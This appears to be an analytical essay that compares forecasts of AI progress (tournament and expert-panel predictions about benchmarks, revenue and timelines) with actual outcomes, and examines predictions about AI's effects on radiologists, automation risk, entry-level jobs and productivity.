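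| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The Olympiad scores work out as follows:

Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.977² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.914² ≈ 0.84

Both groups did far worse than a coin flip, which scores 0.25. The experts had thought gold almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two scores are similar because the Brier score barely separates forecasters who were all confidently wrong.

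A coin flip is a slightly unfair comparison for the three benchmarks. Forecasters gave a range of possible scores, and the table shows the chance they gave to a result as good as the real one. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the real score is equally likely to fall at any percentile of their range, which gives an average Brier score of about 0.33. The experts averaged 0.50 on the three benchmarks and the superforecasters 0.77, so both still did badly. All four results also resulted largely from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

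### Good at the average question, bad at AI

The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the rest of the tournament. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expected more change from any technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

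Over all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Expertise and practice still helped, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its bottom 3%.

After dozens of hours of work, the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

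Superforecasters tend to expect things to stay roughly as they are, which helps to explain why they forecast well in general but badly on AI. That habit works well in most forecasting tournaments, but it led them to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks.

The organisers had hoped to use short-run scores to judge whose long-run warnings to trust, but they found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about catastrophe. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

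### Benchmarks too low, other things too high

An earlier tournament had already shown different results for questions about benchmarks and questions about everything else. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and offered prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

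Overall, the forecasts had no detectable bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but the difference was small enough that it could be chance. When a forecast was too high, it was usually much too high. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median, where it should have fallen four times as often.

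Prieto raises the idea that AI improves quickly while the world responds slowly, but cautions against reading too much into it. Some of the questions about computing power concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

Accuracy was also poor. Metaculus scored forecasts so that treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely earned zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site, and about 30% of them scored below zero. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

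The most accurate benchmark forecasts came from a much less select group. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the year ahead, and 421 people answered. They were enthusiasts, and 73% said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results.

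| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts' baseline is 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% |
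| Annual rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(The two starting figures for SWE-bench and FrontierMath are from before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model.)

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was a little high and two were low. The Cybench forecast was lowest relative to the result. Some respondents had wrongly expected companies to hide good hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

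Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure. The organisers caused part of this error by supplying a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total by December was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling even the correct starting figure gives only $19 billion. The enthusiasts also expected public concern to rise much more than it did, the same error that the AI Futures Project made in its scenario.

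AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. It raised three, for which the median forecasts had been 60% (cyberattacks), 65% (models acting on their own) and 30% (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons). The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. However, three questions are very few, and the forecasters had to predict a company's decision as well as its technology.

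Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were no more accurate. Accuracy on next year's scores is therefore weak evidence of who is right about when human-level AI will arrive, and people who predict the same scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger and more careful exercise in June 2025. Roughly every month, it sends five or six questions to a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public took part in the first three rounds. The experts were 119 people from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies and 68 economists. Many were prominent, and twelve had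 appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

People who accept such invitations may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who replied, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI's risks, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who replied. The organisers gave some answers more weight to correct for this, and the results hardly changed. Economists and people from AI companies also gave similar forecasts, although economists have a reputation as sceptics.

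The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, and on questions that come due soon enough it adds rewards based on a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is an example. Suppose someone believes an event has probability q but reports p. The score they should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term. But (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so forecasters worsen their expected score by either overstating or understating their confidence.

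Even with honest answers and expert panellists, events soon overtook many of the forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
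| Annual rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work in the US assisted by generative AI | Most forecasters: about 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was the worst of these. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, and AI passed that mark more than four years before that deadline. Several months before the experts made their forecast, AI Digest's enthusiasts had predicted results on the same benchmark almost perfectly, though only one year ahead.

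LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes the rapid jump to 33% on the hard set as a sign that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. A reader's comment below the article makes the jump look less dramatic, because the hard set had only 15 problems and 33% means five of them. Before the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The new model added two to that total. Later scores suggest the institute was right anyway, since Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. Some panellists had also expected large gains, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

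The third question used a measure from METR, which times human experts on software tasks and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a new figure of 3 hours 6 minutes while panellists were still answering. The forecast for December was 3.4 hours, and the measure had risen most of the way there in under three weeks.

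The result for work is hard to interpret because the starting figure was later revised. The organisers had told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours in 2024, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panellist who accepted the 2% figure and expected the share to double would have answered 4%. If the later figure is right, the share rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. The forecasters may therefore have underestimated the level and overestimated the growth. It is too early to score their median forecast for 2030, which was 18%.

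Todd calculates that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of events the most, and experts somewhat less. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

### Letting the panel decide

Some of the panel's most interesting questions have no obvious way to be resolved. In the first round, the organisers described three versions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. To make the question resolvable, the organisers asked the panel to predict what percentage of its members would choose each version at the end of 2030. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

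The institute first published these figures as probabilities, writing that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote, for example, might have a 90% chance of winning.

The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is:

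0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.29

One panellist would answer 29%, although she believes 20%. Another might miss the subtlety and answer 20%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the published average probably mixes answers to two questions.

The institute accepted the point and corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Members of the team still defended the method, arguing that if a question can't be resolved, forecasters have no reason to be careful and nobody can ever find out who was right. They also said, fairly, that the report's main findings did not depend on this one question. A simple fix would be to ask experts for both their own probability of the scenario and the share of panellists they expect to choose it.

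Critics also objected to the scenarios themselves, because even the slow one assumed that AI would handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and that robots would load dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress than that still had to choose "slow". In hindsight, the slow scenario looks less ambitious than the critics thought, at least for software.

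In spring 2026 the organisers used the panel's opinion again, for human-level AI. They asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists, and for the likely year if so. Because this is a question about whether a majority will form, the answer really is a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. It is easy to misquote this as "experts expect human-level AI by 2050". The overall chance by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Since the experts' 75% point was 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. (This treats the medians as one person's opinion, so it is only approximate.)

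These answers still depend on who is on the panel at the time and how strictly they read the definition. The persuasion tournament's question about Bostrom has the same weakness, since its answer depends on his judgment alone.

### Why were the forecasts too slow?

Forecasters often didn't believe that a trend would last. The panel's answers about METR's measure are an unusually clear example. A rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months, but the same experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts implicitly expected each doubling to take more than two years from 2027 on. Progress may well slow at some point, but it's less clear why that would happen just after the period forecasters can see.

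Participants in the persuasion tournament were similarly cautious about what drives progress. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6–11% a year and the experts by 6–20%, while Epoch used 34–91%. Over six years, spending would not quite double at 11% a year but would grow almost sixfold at 34%. Anyone who expected such slow growth in spending would naturally have expected modest results.

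Forecasters also had trouble with the shape of benchmark curves. Scores often follow an S-shape, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the top. If a model's odds of solving a problem improve by the same factor at each step, its score might go 2%, 4%, 9%, 18%, 33%, 53%, 71%, 85%, 92%. The early steps look like stagnation, though the odds are improving just as fast as in the middle. Todd underestimated progress on FrontierMath for this reason.

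Forecasters who know about S-curves can still get the answer wrong, though. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% around the end of 2024 to 41% a year later. Extending that S-curve another nine months gives about 91%, close to the 94% that AI reached. But o3 had raised the score to 24% around the start of that year, and a curve that starts at 24% gives only about 55%. The forecast therefore depends on whether the curve starts before or after o3's announcement. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters who argued that scores were on the steep part of the curve made predictions that were too high.

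Progress also sped up after 2024, and Todd, for one, was slow to trust the change. Expecting a partial return to the old pace is good practice in most fields. The speed-up can't fully explain the low forecasts, because Metaculus users had also underestimated benchmark scores before 2024.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that some forecasting experts don't think the pattern of misses needs explaining. Their view is reasonable, because all these questions depend on one technology. When it improves faster than expected, every forecast misses in the same direction, so a little bad luck can produce many misses. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, because forecasters have since had several chances to adjust, and Todd says his own forecasts improved once he had corrected these mistakes in late 2025. Yet in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only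 a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September, which gives the 5% forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

### AI systems as forecasters

That 5% came from both AI and human forecasters, who by then were about equally good at ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems predict real events. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another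 model review the reasoning and choose the final forecast.

AI has also matched the human score, though not yet beaten it, much sooner than most people's forecasts suggested. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes an earlier round of the expert panel, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033.

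The human score on ForecastBench is a weaker benchmark than the word "superforecaster" implies. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that each person answered 20 questions, chosen at random from 200, and the organisers combined the answers. They did this only once, in 2024, and have since estimated how the same people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they do best in teams that keep revising. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also warns that the comparison gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

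Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current market price on some questions, and forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but it adds no information beyond the price. *The copier line* tested 527 entries and found that 437 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, so most would have scored better by copying it more closely.

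Metaculus provides a fairer contest, because its professional forecasters answer new questions every season. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best AI systems, combined as a team, scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

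The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He had changed his mind a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), though he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters. He thinks AI forecasters have an advantage because they can do so much more research. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and he estimates that half an hour of an AI's work would take him a week.

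The evidence above concerns questions that resolve within weeks or months. Predictions about AI's effects on society mostly cover longer periods, and many are conditional, such as what will happen to wages if AI can do office work. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement, but still rank the systems below top human forecasters on such questions.

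Questions about causes are harder still. Suppose an AI forecaster correctly predicts that countries with strict AI laws will have higher unemployment. The laws might have caused the unemployment, or governments might have passed them because people were already losing their jobs. Researchers can't rerun a country's history to find out. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, in which it can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. Researchers can also check predictions about distant turns without waiting decades, but the game's rules stay the same, while AI could change how a real society works.

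## Predictions about jobs and the economy, set against the data

Forecasting AI's effect on jobs means guessing what the systems will be able to do and how employers, customers and governments will respond. Tournament forecasters mostly went wrong by underestimating the technology, but well-known predictions about work have more often been wrong about how quickly the rest of the world would react, which was slower than predicted.

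### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years", a qualification that many retellings omit. That put his outer deadline in late 2026.

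The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton made his prediction, separates it from Hinton's advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could read scans, but whether hospitals would still need radiologists also depended on medicine, law and economics.

The prediction about accuracy failed on the five-year deadline but came fairly close on the ten-year one. As Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, recounts, a 2017 model called CheXNet could already detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But that was one disease on one kind of image. Broader tests came much later:

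| Test | Best AI system | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, September 2025 | 30% correct | 83% correct |
| The same benchmark, November 2025 | 51% correct | 83% correct |
| 200 cases scored for accuracy and confidence, 2026 | 758 points out of 2,000 | 988.7 points |
| Abdominal CT scans, September 2026 | More accurate than 23 of 26 radiologists | Three senior radiologists did better |

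The September 2025 result comes from *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that a general-purpose model had outscored the trainees, who got 45%. The 2026 version of the exam deducts points for confident mistakes but not for "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best models nearly matched radiologists on accuracy alone, but scored lower on the exam mainly because they guessed when they should have referred the case to a doctor.

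The CT result comes from RADAR, a model trained on more than 400,000 scans. According to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), it checks a single abdominal scan for 146 conditions. Given one scan with a condition and one without, it ranks them correctly about 91% of the time on average. Hinton would have been right about this kind of scan reading if he had said ten years and predicted nothing further.

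His advice has held up much worse. AI Forecast Ledger cites a count of US radiologists that rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. An economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the growth over the past ten years at about 10%. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology posts were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* quotes official projections that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

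Radiologists' pay has also risen. Mousa gives an average of $520,000 for 2025, 48% more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey average of $571,000. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over the same decade, so the real increase was about 9% on Mousa's figures.

### Why the job survived

A tool that reads scans eliminates the radiologist's job only if it works reliably in ordinary hospitals, if regulators and insurers let it work alone, if reading scans is most of the job, and if doctors don't respond by ordering more scans. For most of the decade, none of these conditions held.

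Most of the tools answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest CT shows a broken rib. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a normal day's work. Mousa also reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may use different equipment. Models like RADAR address the tools' narrowness, but they arrived only at the end of Hinton's ten years.

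Diagnostic software doesn't always improve doctors' results. In 1998, after promising trials, US regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. A large study then found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while specialists without them found 68%. Many seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

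Newer systems do better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared AI-supported screening in Sweden with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. ecancer reports that in the trial of over 100,000 women, AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%. That reduces 200 readings per 100 women to 112, which is still more than one human reading per woman on average.

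In the United States, the makers of a tool that reads scans without a doctor must show that it will reject scans it can't handle, and they need new approval whenever they retrain it. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

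Reading scans was also only 36% of the job in a 2012 study of three hospitals. Radiologists spent the rest of their time on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Let V be the number of scans relative to before, and t the time per reading relative to before. If the other work grows in line with the number of scans, the total work for radiologists is:

W = V × (0.64 + 0.36 × t)

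In RADAR's reading trial, the model cut doctors' average reading time by 30.7%, so t = 0.693. US radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so V = 1.25. With these values, W ≈ 1.11, or about 11% more work, even though each scan takes less time to read.

The answer depends heavily on the 36% figure for time spent reading scans. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans. If reading takes up 90% of their time, the same calculation gives W ≈ 0.90, or 10% less work.

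Reading scans faster can increase the number of scans ordered. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Canadian hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Mousa found that no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change. Results came back sooner, doctors ordered more tests, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

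Hinton has since corrected himself. In a May 2025 New York Times interview, which appeared in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), he said he had meant only image analysis. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he still thinks he was right about the direction, and that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". The article also reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models in radiology and has increased its number of radiologists from about 260 to over 400.

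AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's prediction as missed because the number of radiologists kept growing. That growth is a fair test of his advice, but not of what he said about accuracy. The advice also covered a longer period than people usually remember, since someone who started training in 2016 would qualify around 2022 and might work until the 2050s. Nobody knows whether hospitals will still need radiologists then.

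Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job looked unusually easy to automate, so its survival should reassure people in other jobs. But the licensing and payment rules that protect radiologists don't protect most workers. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York's public hospitals as saying AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", though the article disputes this. Machines have taken over much faster where mistakes have minor consequences and no licence is needed. Mousa notes that they make 94% of content-moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

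### The 47% estimate

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Many people took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne started from a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about, using 1 if computers could do all of the occupation's tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then described every occupation by nine features that they thought would make work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others.

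A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, worked out from the 70 labels how the nine features went with being automatable. It then scored 702 occupations. In simplified form, it gave each one a score f, which was higher the more the occupation resembled those labelled 1, and turned it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if they estimated the probability that it could be automated at above 0.7. About 47% of American workers were in these occupations, and 33% were in occupations with a probability below 0.3.

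The probability refers to what would be technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. So their figure is closer to a conditional prediction than a forecast of unemployment.

Their method also treats everyone in an occupation alike. Suppose 20 of 100 bookkeepers only enter figures, while the other 80 also advise clients. If the classifier marks bookkeeping as high-risk, the method counts all 100 as at risk, although a machine could replace only the 20.

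Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, tried to fix this with a survey in which individual workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, then calculated a probability for each worker. Only 9% of workers, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries, had a probability above 70%. Most people in occupations rated as high-risk did at least some tasks that were hard to automate, such as working in a group or dealing with customers face to face.

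Both figures depend on the same 70 labels, because Arntz and colleagues used the earlier probabilities as their starting point. If the Oxford researchers misjudged what would be difficult for machines, the 9% would be wrong as well.

The jobs marked as risky did grow more slowly. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in the OECD study *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, used a later, task-based set of risk scores for 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment still grew by about 6% in high-risk occupations, compared with 18% in low-risk ones, so the scores were some guide to which jobs would struggle. Handel (2022), writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, found little sign that job losses in such occupations were speeding up. Slow growth may also have other causes, such as trade, and several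 of these jobs were struggling long before 2013.

The individual scores look odd now. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% chance of being automatable but customer service representatives only 55%, which kept them out of the high-risk group. Mathematicians got about 5% and software application developers about 4%. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Originality was supposed to protect workers from automation, but it has been less of an obstacle than dexterity. However, the forecast's "decade or two" does not end until 2033.

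### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also said unemployment could reach 10–20%. The United States has not had a rate above 15% since the 1930s. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

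Because he said "could", the statement is a warning, but it has a clearer time frame than most warnings, from May 2026 to May 2030. Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026, with most of the period still to come.

The warning will be hard to grade even then. Amodei didn't define an entry-level job, and the verdict may depend on whether a judge counts the people employed or the people hired. Suppose a junior post lasts three years and firms suddenly halve their hiring. After one year, only one of the three yearly intakes is half-sized, so junior employment has fallen by just 17%. It takes three years to fall by half. A collapse in hiring could therefore be well under way before employment figures showed it clearly.

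Some evidence, summarised in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), suggests that young workers are having trouble. The best-known study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), found that after generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations were hardly affected. The drop is sizeable, but it is relative. If young people's employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, their employment in the most exposed jobs would have fallen by only about 4%.

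Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to compare workers within the same companies, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the result. But a change that hit particular occupations could explain it. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

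Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline in Denmark. It was no stronger at companies that had adopted generative AI, which is some evidence against AI as the cause. AI could still be responsible, because a company that hasn't adopted it might stop hiring juniors in the expectation that AI will soon do their work, or might lose business to a rival that uses it. Two other studies that Karger and colleagues cite found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable and that wages in the sectors most exposed to AI had not fallen. Much of this evidence predates the programming agents of 2026.

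Company announcements are weaker evidence. Snap and Block cited AI when they laid off thousands of people, but a company that has hired too many people has good reason to blame AI instead. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suspect that AI is closing off entry to occupations by taking over the routine work beginners used to learn from. They don't measure this, and they describe a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, which shows that employers are looking for people rather than turning them away.

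### Call centres, productivity and GDP

Call centre employment has shown one of the clearest declines so far. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Because the figure is global, moving work between countries can't explain all of the decline. But customers were also switching to self-service apps and websites, and the effect of that switch can't be separated from the effect of chatbots in the data. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the people who left call centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay, a loss that unemployment figures don't measure.

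If AI were making the whole economy more efficient, output per hour should eventually grow faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in non-farm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to its average since the Second World War. The figure combines AI's effect with other influences, such as new equipment and the business cycle.

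A real gain from AI could easily go unnoticed in the productivity data. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel learned that generative AI assisted about 5.7% of American work hours by the end of 2025. If it made those hours a third more productive, overall productivity would have risen by about 1.9% (0.057 × 0.33). Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is roughly 0.6% a year, smaller than many ordinary swings in the data.

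AI has affected the economy more visibly through construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is small for such a large investment because most of the money goes on imports. These gains come from building AI rather than using it, and would shrink if the building stopped. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". His estimate depends on an assumption about what investors would otherwise have done with the money, which nobody can observe.

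### Slow adoption, or a late rush?

AI can now prove famous theorems, yet productivity is growing at an ordinary rate. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast it affects society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much office work has no test as clear as whether a proof is valid.

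Electric motors are the usual historical comparison. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the rest of the building as it was, which saved little. The big gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the work. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be at a similar stage. In radiology, too, the tools improved years before hospitals, insurers and regulators were ready to rely on them.

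But slow adoption could excuse any failed prediction about jobs, because a forecaster can always say that the effects are still coming. The explanation is more convincing if it also predicts where effects will come first, which should be in work where mistakes do little harm, results are easy to check and no licence is required. Content moderation, call centres and programming fit that description fairly well.

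Others reply that slow effects now don't guarantee slow effects later. AI arrives over the internet, so a company can start using it without rebuilding anything. More importantly, partial and full automation can have opposite effects on employment. Automating part of a job makes each worker more productive and can increase demand for workers, but that protection disappears once machines can do all of it. James Bessen found that machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the US cotton industry during the nineteenth century, while the number of weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold much more. Employment fell in the twentieth century, when people had most of the cloth they wanted and machines kept improving.

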